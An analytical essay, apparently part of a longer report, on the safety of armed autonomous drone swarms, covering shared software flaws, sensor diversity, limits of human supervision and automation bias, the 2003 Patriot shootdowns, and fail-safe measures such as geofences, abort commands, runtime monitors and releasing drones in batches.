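Filters that reject unusual reports can also reject correct ones. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested an older filter in simulations where robots estimated what share of a floor was white. The filter accepted only estimates within 10 percentage points of the swarm's current average. When half of the original robots were hostile, they pulled the average toward zero, and the filter then rejected correct estimates from normal robots that joined later. In an armed swarm, a similar filter could discard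 the report of the only scout that had correctly identified a vehicle as a harvester.

Their own system let robots expel suspects by vote. About every eight minutes, each robot listed the members it suspected, and the swarm removed any robot that appeared on at least half of the lists. Newcomers had to contribute ten valid estimates before they could vote. The harshest test began with 12 normal robots and added two hostile ones for every robot expelled. Hostile robots at times made up 80 per cent of the swarm but ended up as less than a third of it. When newcomers could vote after a single valid estimate, hostile robots took over. In a demonstration with eight real robots, the swarm shrank in a similar way.

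The system also expelled normal robots, especially when the hostile ones kept their estimates close to the average. Both this and the eight-minute interval would be serious drawbacks for an armed swarm, because it could finish an attack before the first vote and might expel the one scout that was right.

### Many copies of one flaw

Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that copying software makes failures both larger and more alike. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, but identical weapons with the same flaw may well do so. Scharre measures the danger by "damage potential", the harm a weapon can do before someone corrects it. For a whole force, this grows with the number of copies in use.

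A shared flaw can leave the average number of mistakes unchanged while making the worst case far worse. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones a day and each has a 1 per cent chance of striking the wrong target. If the errors are independent, there will be about ten wrong strikes a day and rarely more than twenty. If all the errors come from a flaw that affects every drone on one day in a hundred, the average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 wrong strikes happen on the same day. An army could easily use the drones for two months without seeing a mistake.

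Scharre's clearest example of identical software failing at once is a failure aboard eight American F-22 fighters that involved no weapons. On their first deployment to the Pacific, the jets lost their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Each had its own pilot and computers, but all eight ran the same software, and testing had not revealed the fault.

He also draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. There, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and made it shut off two cooling pumps. Someone had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Another valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this happened within 13 seconds, but the operators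 took more than two hours to discover the stuck valve. Perrow concluded that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are too complex for anyone to foresee every interaction and so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can react.

A swarm fits this description if it assigns targets within seconds of detecting them. One of Scharre's cases also began with a false track. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. Its operator brought the battery to readiness while it was in automatic mode, and it fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the interceptor had homed in on that aircraft.

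Nine days earlier, another Patriot had shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. These were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and an official review estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With that many observations, even a tiny chance of error in each one can lead to several deaths.

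The theory of normal accidents doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. If each mission has a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 missions is 63 per cent, but an army might accept that risk if its existing weapons were worse. Scharre himself says that engineers have made nuclear power and space travel safer without eliminating accidents. He also notes that a drone that destroys itself on impact can hit at most one wrong target, so the commander's eight attack drones can make at most eight wrong strikes. A larger disaster could happen only if the army launched more swarms with the same flaw before anyone noticed the first mistake.

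His contrast between people and machines is too sharp in one respect. People who rely on the same wrong information also make the same mistake, as the reviewers did before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and individual judgement offers little protection against this.

### Mixing sensors and software

One reply to Scharre is that an army could give its drones different sensors or software, so that fewer of them fail in the same way. In the voting example, this helps only if no single program accounts for a majority of the votes. The table assumes that each program has its own flaw, which makes all the scouts running that program wrong together 5 per cent of the time, and that the flaws of different programs occur independently. Each scout is still wrong 10 per cent of the time.

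| Programs on the five scouts | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| One program on all five | 5.1% |
| One program on three, another on two | 5.8% |
| Two programs on two scouts each, a third on one | 2.3% |
| Five different programs | 0.9% |

Giving two of the five scouts a different program makes the result slightly worse, because the flaw in the other three scouts' program can still decide the vote by itself, and the second program adds a flaw of its own. With three programs, no single flaw can decide the vote.

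Different programs don't necessarily fail independently. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile defence problem. They ran the versions on a million test cases and found that several versions failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers had made mistakes in handling the same difficult cases. Recognition programs from different companies may likewise share weaknesses if the companies trained them on similar images.

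Language models may have the same problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns of "monoculture collapse", in which AI agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. The paper is about office software, but the developers of the Russian "Serafim" project planned to have a small language model on their drones decide when to attack.

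Sensors in different places can also make the same mistake if something in their surroundings misleads them all. *When Weak Reports Matter* (2026) examines radio receivers that work together to locate drones. When a wall reflects the signal on its way to a drone and back, the drone can appear to be behind the wall, and several receivers may report the same false position. In one test, the system reported 25 positions that matched no real drone. When the researchers removed the reflections, all 25 disappeared, and the system located 32 of 40 drones to within five metres, up from 24. Adding more receivers of the same kind could have confirmed the false positions, whereas a camera would have shown no drone there.

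For an armed swarm, the important figure is how often the same vehicle fools two kinds of sensor. Suppose that a camera and an infrared sensor each recognise 90 per cent of targets and mistake 2 per cent of other vehicles for targets, and that the swarm attacks only when both identify a target. If their errors are independent, the two together will recognise 81 per cent of targets and mistake only 0.04 per cent of other vehicles for targets. In a district where 1 per cent of vehicles are targets, 95 per cent of the vehicles that both sensors identified as targets would really be targets. If half of each sensor's false alarms came from vehicles that fool both, the figure would be only about 45 per cent.

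Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this overlap for armed drones. It would be fairly easy to measure by running both systems on the same footage of known vehicles and counting how many vehicles both misidentify.

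## Human supervision: who can notice and stop a mistake

A person who looks at a target before the strike can catch a swarm's errors because people, like a second kind of sensor, tend to make different mistakes from the recognition software. Suppose that, in the district where only 9 of about 29 reported targets are real, a supervisor rejects 90 per cent of the wrong reports and approves 95 per cent of the right ones. The share of approved strikes aimed at real targets then rises from 31 to 81 per cent. If the supervisor properly examines only half of the reports and accepts the software's label for the others, the share rises to only 44 per cent.

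To check a target properly, a supervisor needs a radio link that can carry a picture from the drone and a refusal back to it. The picture matters because a message reading "tank, 84 per cent" only repeats the software's classification. The supervisor needs evidence that the software didn't use, such as a wider view showing that the "tank" is a combine harvester, or a map of where friendly troops are, and enough time to examine it before the drone strikes. The supervisor also needs the authority to refuse, which means little if superiors demand explanations only for refusals.

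Scharre counts the ability to predict a system's behaviour as part of controlling it. A supervisor who doesn't know that the software confuses harvesters with tanks has little reason to double-check when it reports a tank.

### The tests in Wales and Florida

On 28 April 2026, Applied Intuition UK and its partners flew eight quadcopters near Usk in south-east Wales to show Britain's Ministry of Defence their swarm work. Two scouted ahead and found an inflatable T-90 tank, personnel carrier and rocket launcher. They alerted their handlers, who gave permission to attack, according to *British drones target 'Russian' forces in war drills* (2026), an unsigned repost of a Daily Mail report. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), which relays The Telegraph, gives a similar account and adds that the strike was simulated. The operators worked from a shipping container,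 notionally 80 kilometres behind the front. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) reports that each drone also had its own human pilot that day, as a safety requirement.

In Wales, the software proposed targets and a person decided whether to attack them. The published accounts don't describe what the operator saw, which could have been live video, a still picture or just a symbol on a map. They also omit how long the decision took and whether the operator decided on each target separately. No account mentions a tractor or an ambulance among the dummy targets, so the test is not evidence that the operator would have refused to attack one.

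In Auterion's test at Camp Blanding in Florida that January, one operator commanded three armed drones, which destroyed three targets. According to the company (Auterion, 2026), the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation flying, collision avoidance and the final approach. Hambling (2026) writes in *Pentagon’s Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment* that the operator clicks on each of the three targets and the drones do the rest. The drones share which target each is heading for, and if one is lost, another takes over its target.

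A person picked the targets in Florida, so the recognition software could not propose a harvester as a target. This is a stronger safeguard than having a person approve the software's suggestions, but it works only when a person can already see the target. A drone could still lock on to the wrong vehicle during its final approach, and the accounts don't say whether the operator could watch for that. The operator could disarm the whole swarm at will, but Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Hambling that each drone will still try to hit its target if all communication fails. An enemy who jams the link would therefore also prevent the operator from stopping the attack.

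It is also unclear how much AI the Florida test involved. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) describes one drone leading three others to a column of inflatable tanks. The defence official interviewed for it did not specify whether or how the drones used AI.

Both tests used inflatable vehicles as targets. On a battlefield, an inflatable tank is a decoy, and a good supervisor should refuse to waste a drone on it. In the tests, attacking the inflatables was correct, so neither test could show whether the operator would have noticed the difference between a decoy and a real vehicle.

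One person can also examine three targets carefully. But Auterion's software has already controlled 20 drones in a US Army exercise in Hawaii, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. Meier wants to speed up attacks until "decision-to-impact happens faster than the enemy can react". A supervisor who notices a mistake after approving a strike has to stop it in that same interval. Critics at a Washington hearing in September raised a related worry, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

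### Sixty reports in ten minutes

If a large swarm sends 60 target reports in ten minutes and a supervisor needs 20 seconds to check each one, the checks take 20 minutes in total. If the supervisor works through them in order, the last report waits almost ten minutes for a decision. In that time, a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour travels about five kilometres.

To keep up, the supervisor has to skip half of the reports, approve them in batches or trust the software's label. Approving ten targets in one 20-second check leaves two seconds for each picture. A skipped report leads to no attack when a human is in the loop, but all 30 skipped reports lead to attacks when the human is on the loop. By the district's figures, about 21 of those attacks would be on the wrong vehicle.

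With a second supervisor, the team could just keep up on average, but it would fall behind when 20 reports arrive in one minute. Better software would help more. The software in this example mistakes 2 per cent of ordinary vehicles for targets. Halving that rate would reduce the number of reports from 60 to about 39, which is still 13 minutes' work for one supervisor. One supervisor could keep up only if the software mistook no more than about one in 200 ordinary vehicles for a target.

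### One commander and a hundred robots

Field exercises have shown that one person can direct far more than three drones. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET in which teams sent swarms of drones and ground robots into mock towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of one team's commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days, a single commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

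The commanders ran prepared plans or chose manoeuvres, such as surveying a building, rather than steering individual vehicles. The software could pick suitable vehicles nearby. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these into a workload score out of 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 scores, 3.2 per cent reached that threshold, or about half an hour in 17 hours. Adams said in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that the scores crossed the threshold frequently, but only for a few minutes at a time.

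Adams and colleagues firmly answer yes to the question in their title. Their evidence supports this for directing a swarm, but it comes from only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. A separate crew looked after the vehicles and changed their batteries. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes using the final exercise to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles with another OFFSET system.

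The exercise is weak evidence about whether a commander would notice a wrong target. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood for civilians, enemies and bombs. The robots read the tags and looked them up in a table, so the commander never had to judge whether a picture showed a tank or a harvester. The researchers also couldn't measure the commander's visual workload, because their eye tracker didn't fit with the headset, and used an average from a computer model instead. That workload would increase if the commander had to examine 60 pictures.

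Sudden changes in a swarm's size may make supervision harder. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips hardly affected accuracy, though after a small reduction people often still felt the strain of the larger swarm. When the number rose by eight, people did worse than those who had already been watching a swarm of the larger size. The participants were online volunteers with a simple task, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software could do most of this monitoring. A supervisor who receives a sudden burst of target reports might have similar trouble, but the experiment didn't test that.

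### When the supervisor trusts the label

Even a supervisor with enough time may accept a wrong label. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on automated advice. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in 1999, students monitored gauges during a simulated flight. Some also had an automated aid that usually announced important events. The students knew that the gauges were always accurate. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those working without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

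Professional training doesn't necessarily prevent this. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, airline pilots in a simulator received a false automated warning of an engine fire, and all of them shut down the engine. About two-thirds later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, though no other instrument had shown any. Drone supervisors could misremember in the same way, so an army would need recordings of their screens to investigate a wrong strike reliably.

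People can trust machines too little as well as too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system. Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Frequent false alarms can also teach people to ignore warnings. A drone supervisor who ignored most reports would miss real targets, but would endanger civilians less than one who approved everything.

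One precaution would be to show the supervisor the picture first and reveal the software's label only after the supervisor has judged it. This takes longer, and the picture must be sharp enough to judge. Some airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to check whether screeners notice them. An army could insert pictures of harvesters labelled as tanks into training missions and count how many the supervisors reject.

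### The Patriot shootdowns

People were supervising both Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq and Kuwait in 2003. The first aircraft, a British Tornado, was carrying Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams back to its base in Kuwait. As it descended, the Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew saw a missile on their screen coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

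A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the computer's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the threat known to exist in Iraq. The Patriot crew had completed their training, but it had concentrated on generic threats and had not prepared them to recognise false alarms. It taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and had a poorer picture of the air traffic.

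The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been risky because a real missile could have killed them, but the crew had very little evidence to weigh that risk. The label and the flight path on the screen came from the same system, and the missing reply was ambiguous because neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would have replied.

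A person approved the attack on the Tornado, but it is doubtful that anyone meant to fire on the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. The battery's launchers were on standby when the false missile track appeared, which should have left time for a human decision. The order to bring them to readiness was apparently meant only as preparation, but because the system was in automatic mode, it launched the interceptors. A crew with the authority to refuse an attack can still lose the chance to do so if they don't understand which setting allows the machine to fire.

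In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, there were few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns, criticised the crews for trusting automation without question. In 2017, he was still warning that people are poor at monitoring an automatic system for long periods and then taking over within seconds, and that the army's training had not solved the problem.

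### A mistake with every source in agreement

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) uses his own wrong decision to argue for keeping people involved in lethal decisions. In August 2009, his US Army Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

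Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse with a target. On the ground, he argues, a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers tell the difference by judging intentions and social cues. He thinks software can only compare its input with patterns from its training, and that more data and computing power won't change that. He concedes that AI might have helped in 2009 by combining sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions.

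His example fits poorly with the first part of his argument, because an experienced officer with a radio, air support and three agreeing sources still got it wrong. The sources may not have been independent. Once the intercepts had led the platoon to expect an approaching enemy, the snipers and gunners would have been more likely to see movement as hostile. More people looking for the enemy would not necessarily have helped, but a reliable map of the Rangers' own positions might have. The example better supports using people and software together than relying on human judgement alone.

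Several writers go further than Ramos. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and thinks rationally. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that well-designed weapons under suitable controls could make the use of force more ethical. Bo, replying to Heller, challenges both setting humans against machines and the claim that machines will achieve unprecedented accuracy.

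Human error in war is common, but counting wrong strikes isn't enough to settle the dispute, because the count leaves out attacks that soldiers called off when something looked wrong. Nobody knows how many of those a machine would have carried out. Ramos's case also shows an advantage of having people involved after a mistake. He learned of the mistake from a panicked radio call and immediately took responsibility. Troops under attack from an autonomous swarm could make the same call, but it would help only if someone could still reach the drones.

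### Approving a group of targets

Asking for a single decision on a whole group can reduce a supervisor's workload. But if each of ten target reports has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is about 60 per cent. A supervisor who can only accept or reject the complete list must either risk a wrong strike or give up all ten targets, of which nine or ten are probably right. A display that lets the supervisor remove one vehicle from the list avoids this choice, though someone still has to look at each picture.

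Suppose the commander examines pictures of the six vehicles in the wood and approves an attack on all of them. This can prevent the swarm from attacking a harvester that the software had listed as a tank, but not a vehicle whose crew surrenders after the commander has looked. If the approval covers only those six vehicles, and the scouts have kept each of them in view, the ambulance that arrives later is not on the list of targets. If it covers any armoured vehicle in the square, the swarm can attack the ambulance without further approval.

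The software can safely change some things after approval. In Florida, a second drone could take over a lost drone's target because the person had chosen the target rather than which drone would strike it. Changing what counts as a target is much riskier. In March, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon was seeking swarms able "to adjust confidence thresholds and classification types" during missions. An operator who notices too many false alarms could then raise the threshold to reduce them. But if someone lowers it or adds a class after the commander has approved a group, the approval may extend to vehicles the commander never considered.

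Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement throughout an attack, instead of concentrating on what an operator can do after switching the weapon on. This makes sense because people can catch a wrong order or an outdated map before it reaches the swarm. But however careful they are before launch, they can't account for an ambulance that arrives afterwards unless the swarm has to get human approval again when the scene changes.

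## Fail-safe design: limiting and stopping a swarm

A supervisor who is overloaded or out of radio contact can't stop a wrong strike, so designers also build limits into the drones themselves. A fail-safe system responds to a fault by entering a harmless state, which for a weapon usually means not attacking. A fail-operational system continues its mission despite the fault. Either response can be right when a scout drone stops transmitting. If it crashed, another drone should take over its work, but if its operator shut it down because it was reporting combine harvesters as tanks, the swarm should not attack.

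### Limits set before launch

Limits set before launch work without a radio link. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* compares instructing a swarm in advance to giving a soldier orders. But a soldier who finds a clinic where the orders described a barracks can stop and ask, while a drone applies only the limits its software can check.

| Limit | Errors it contains | Errors it doesn't contain |
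|---|---|---|
| Area | False alarms outside the boundary | Wrong targets inside it; a boundary in the wrong place |
| Time | Attacks on vehicles that arrive after the deadline | Mistakes before the deadline |
| Number of drones | The total number of wrong strikes | The share of strikes that are wrong |
| Number of attacks | Repetition of a mistake | The first mistakes |
| Classes of target | Attacks on objects the software correctly identifies as something else | A harvester the software labels as a tank |
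| No-strike list | Attacks on protected sites at known positions | Sites missing from the list; anything that moves |

A geofence needs a margin for navigation errors. Suppose the commander allows attacks in a square two kilometres on each side, and the drones may be up to 350 metres from the position their instruments show. If fragments can injure people 100 metres from an explosion, the software has to keep attacks 450 metres inside the boundary to protect everyone beyond it. That leaves a square 1.1 kilometres on each side, or 30 per cent of the original area. With a navigation error of only 50 metres, the drones could use 72 per cent of the original area.

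A time limit should start when a person last checked the area, which may be well before take-off. If vehicles enter the area at random times, at an average of one an hour, the chance that at least one arrives is 28 per cent within 20 minutes of the check and 8 per cent within five minutes.

Limiting the number of attacks is hard because a drone that has lost contact can't track how many attacks the others have made. One solution is to assign permission to attack before launch. If only three of the commander's eight attack drones carry a code that lets them arm, the swarm can make at most three attacks, even if every radio fails. But if the enemy shoots down those three, the other five can't replace them.

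A swarm should be allowed to attack far fewer classes of object than its software can recognise. Removing "truck" from the list of permitted targets protects trucks, but the software should still be trained to recognise them. Otherwise it might label a truck as a personnel carrier, and the swarm could attack it.

A no-strike list is unreliable when it is out of date, as the lists were before the strikes in Belgrade and Minab. It also can't protect the ambulance that drives into the wood, because the list covers fixed locations and an ambulance moves.

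### A target inside a human-drawn map

In a Swedish test, a drone chose its own target within limits that people had set. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported in September that the drone had relied on a map drawn by humans. Internetua's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the article, places the test on a snow-covered range in January. People set the parameters and pressed the start button. The drone, BAE Systems' ALMA, detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and bombed it. Its AI came from the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems. BAE's press release about the event didn't mention the strike.

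If the map worked as an attack boundary, it protected everything outside the range. Inside the range, safety depended on keeping people out, so that an attack on the wrong piece of equipment would hurt nobody. A human-drawn boundary around a wood where farmers are working would give much less protection, because the farmers would be inside it.

A pilot stood by throughout but never had to intervene, and the drone never lost its connection. The test is therefore evidence that the software could rank and attack targets by itself, but not that the drone would behave safely after losing contact with its operator.

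Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how such a drone chooses a target. It describes a winter test at Karlskoga with another airframe and other types of target, so it may concern a different flight. The software scores every detected object with a weighted formula, and the drone pursues the highest-scoring one. If a higher-scoring object appears during the flight, the drone can switch to it without an operator's approval.

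If the only object in the area is a snow plough that the software has labelled as a missile launcher, the snow plough will still rank first. The drone therefore also needs a minimum score for attacking. Scaleout mentions a confidence threshold for resuming the pursuit of a target the drone has lost from view, but does not mention a geofence or an abort command.

When the drone loses sight of its target, it flies to the last recorded position and keeps looking. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour will be 500 metres away after a minute, and the drone may find a different vehicle in its place. Scaleout's software records the time of the last sighting, so it could apply a simple time limit, such as abandoning the attack after ten seconds without seeing the target.

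### Stopping drones in flight

Suppose an operator sees the first drone hit a harvester and wants to stop the other seven. The operator could recall them, but they would carry their warheads back to the people who launched them, and they would need enough battery for the return flight. A drone that can fly for 20 minutes at 20 metres per second covers 24 kilometres, so if it must always be able to return, it can attack only within 12 kilometres of its base.

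An abort command makes a drone break off its attack, but the drone does not necessarily return. The operator of Fire Shadow, a loitering munition from a team led by the European missile maker MBDA, can divert it at the last moment if a non-combatant appears, according to Army Technology. How late the operator can do this depends on the drone's height and speed. A drone diving from 300 metres at 50 metres per second hits the ground in six seconds. If the radio adds a one-second delay and the operator takes two seconds to react, the operator has to spot the person within the first three seconds, and sooner in practice, because the drone also needs enough height to turn away.

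Disarming prevents the warhead from exploding but doesn't stop the drone. The Harpoon missile that hit the merchant ship *Jagvivek* had only a dummy warhead but still killed a sailor. Operators should therefore disarm the drone and also order it to fly somewhere empty.

Self-destruction keeps a live warhead from being left in a field or captured by the enemy. The QLM-40, a 4.2-kilogram loitering munition from the Spanish company Arquimea, can abort its attack and destroy itself, according to Ing and Fiorenza (2021). But an explosion over a village could injure the people the operator was trying to protect. An alternative that avoids an explosion is self-deactivation, in which a part the warhead needs, usually a battery, runs down permanently.

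All these commands have to reach the drone, and the drone has to verify that they are genuine. Otherwise the enemy could send a stop command. The codes that keep out forgeries can also block a genuine command, for example if a unit has the wrong key.

Requiring a second confirmation before arming keeps the warhead safe until the drone receives approval from a person or from a sensor that had no part in choosing the target. If the radio fails, the drone does not attack, whereas a drone that relies on a stop command could not be called off. Trains have long used the same principle in the dead man's handle, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

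### How a runtime monitor works

Some faults develop too fast for any operator to respond. A runtime monitor can react in a fraction of a second. It is a simple program that checks a complex one and overrides it when a limit is about to be broken. Because the monitor is short, engineers can examine every rule in it much more thoroughly than they can examine a neural network.

Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, designed a monitor for swarms that search for missing people. It runs on separate hardware in each drone and works in four steps:

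1. Sensors report the motor speeds, battery voltage, quality of satellite positioning and strength of the radio signal.
2. The monitor compares these with fixed thresholds and rates the drone's propulsion, navigation and communications as nominal, degraded or failed.
3. It enforces a response. A drone with a damaged motor has to slow down, one with poor satellite positioning has to land, and one that loses contact with the other drones has to return to base.
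4. The drone broadcasts the three ratings, and the others take over any work it can no longer do.

In the paper's example, a motor loses 40 per cent of its thrust. The monitor is supposed to detect this within 50 milliseconds and limit the drone's speed within 100. The drone is supposed to broadcast its condition within 200 milliseconds, and its neighbours are supposed to reassign its search area within 500. Nobody has built the system, so these are design targets. They are also tight, because with the paper's sample figures for a worst-case motor fault, the drone tips too far to recover after about 93 milliseconds.

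The return-to-base rule applies before the link fails completely. The monitor sends a drone home if it has received no regular signal from the other drones for a set time, or if the radio signal becomes too weak relative to the noise. If the drones lose contact only with the ground station, they replan among themselves and continue.

That is sensible for a search, where the drones can keep looking for a missing hiker without supervision. In an armed swarm, the people who can stop an attack are usually at the ground station, so losing contact with it should at least restrict what the drones may attack, even if they can still communicate with one another. The landing rule would also need changing, because near a front where satellite jamming is routine, it could land a whole swarm of armed drones in enemy territory.

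Giacomossi and colleagues set a maximum rate for each hazard:

| Hazard | Severity | Maximum rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Collision involving several drones | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |
| Unauthorised control of the swarm | Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |
| Uncontrolled crash of one drone | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Loss of the command link | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Failure to detect the search target | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |

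To meet the limit for crashes, the monitor has to catch nearly every dangerous fault. The paper assumes that the flight computer develops such a fault once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor's own hardware fails dangerously once in 100 million. If *C* is the share of flight-computer faults that the monitor catches, the crash rate is

10⁻⁴ × (1 − *C*) + 10⁻⁸

This is below 10⁻⁷ only if *C* is above 0.9991, so the monitor may miss at most 9 faults in 10,000. If the flight computer were ten times less reliable, the monitor could miss only 9 in 100,000.

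The hazard table has no entry for false alarms. A search drone that mistakes a log for a person wastes a few minutes, but the same mistake by an armed drone could belong in the most serious category. If designers allowed false alarms no more often than crashes, the limit would be one in 10 million hours. A drone that examined 100 ordinary vehicles an hour, with software that mistakes 2 per cent of them for targets, would raise two false alarms an hour, or 20 million times the limit. To meet the limit, a monitor would have to catch all but one in 20 million of these false alarms.

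A monitor that checks only motors, position and radio signals cannot detect a wrong target, because a drone that is about to strike a harvester may be in perfect condition. Such a monitor can enforce a boundary, a time limit or a rule about arming. Checking the target requires a second view of it, which will have its own errors.

Designers need to be even more careful with the rule that healthy drones take over a failed drone's work. MBDA plans a similar rule for its Spear missiles. When one missile stops communicating, the others treat it as lost and redistribute the targets so that they always hit the most important one, a company representative told FlightGlobal. MBDA keeps a human operator in the loop. Without one, this rule could undo an abort. If an operator destroys a drone because it is heading for a clinic, and the others detect only that it has stopped communicating, one of them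 may take over the clinic as a target.

When a drone in an armed swarm aborts a strike, it should broadcast the reason. If its motor is damaged, the swarm should reassign the strike to another drone, but if the target is a clinic, every drone should remove it from its target list. A drone can be designed to keep flying after a fault (fail-operational), so that it doesn't fall on someone's house, and also to hold its fire (fail-safe).

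### A hundred drones and twelve minutes

Even a perfect stop command comes too late for the strikes that have already happened. Suppose an army releases 100 single-use drones, and each takes 20 minutes on average to find and strike something. If a drone that is still flying has the same chance of striking in every minute, the expected number of strikes after *t* minutes is

100 × (1 − e^(−*t*/20))

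After 12 minutes, this gives 100 × (1 − 0.55), or about 45 strikes. If 5 per cent of strikes are wrong, about two of the 45 have hit a wrong target. If a shared flaw makes every strike wrong, all 45 have. Smaller releases and faster stops reduce both numbers:

| Drones released | Stopped after | Strikes | Wrong if 5% are wrong | Wrong if all are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 minutes | 45 | 2.3 | 45 |
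| 100 | 6 minutes | 26 | 1.3 | 26 |
| 100 | 3 minutes | 14 | 0.7 | 14 |
| 20 | 12 minutes | 9 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 20 | 3 minutes | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |

Releasing a fifth as many drones results in a fifth as many wrong strikes. Halving the time to six minutes reduces wrong strikes slightly less than halving the number of drones, because strikes are most frequent at the start, when the most drones are in the air.

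Most of the 12 minutes passes while people notice the problem and decide what to do. The swarm at first makes about five strikes a minute, so if all of them are wrong, the first wrong strike comes after about 12 seconds on average. If only 5 per cent are wrong, it comes after about four minutes. If a flaw affects every strike, an operator who receives a picture of each target just before impact could in principle notice it within the first minute. If the drones send no pictures, the army may learn of the mistake only when someone reaches the site.

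The figures also assume that every drone receives the stop command. After 12 minutes, 55 drones are still flying. If jamming blocks the command to half of them and those drones have enough battery to continue, the total could eventually exceed 70 strikes.

The army could instead release ten drones, look at what they hit, and only then release more. A flaw that affects every strike could then cause at most ten wrong strikes before someone had a chance to notice. Waiting gives the enemy time to hide, and the first ten strikes wouldn't expose a flaw that appears only when later drones reach a village. But releasing the drones in batches is the only measure in the example that firmly limits the harm from a shared flaw without depending on a radio command.

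### Torpedoes, mines and cluster munitions

Governments have written similar limits into law-of-war treaties for more than a century. These treaties give an idea of which safety features states have accepted and how well those features worked, though none was written for swarms.

The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines also forbids torpedoes that don't become harmless after missing their target. The same article requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. This requirement resembles a rule for drones that lose their communication link.

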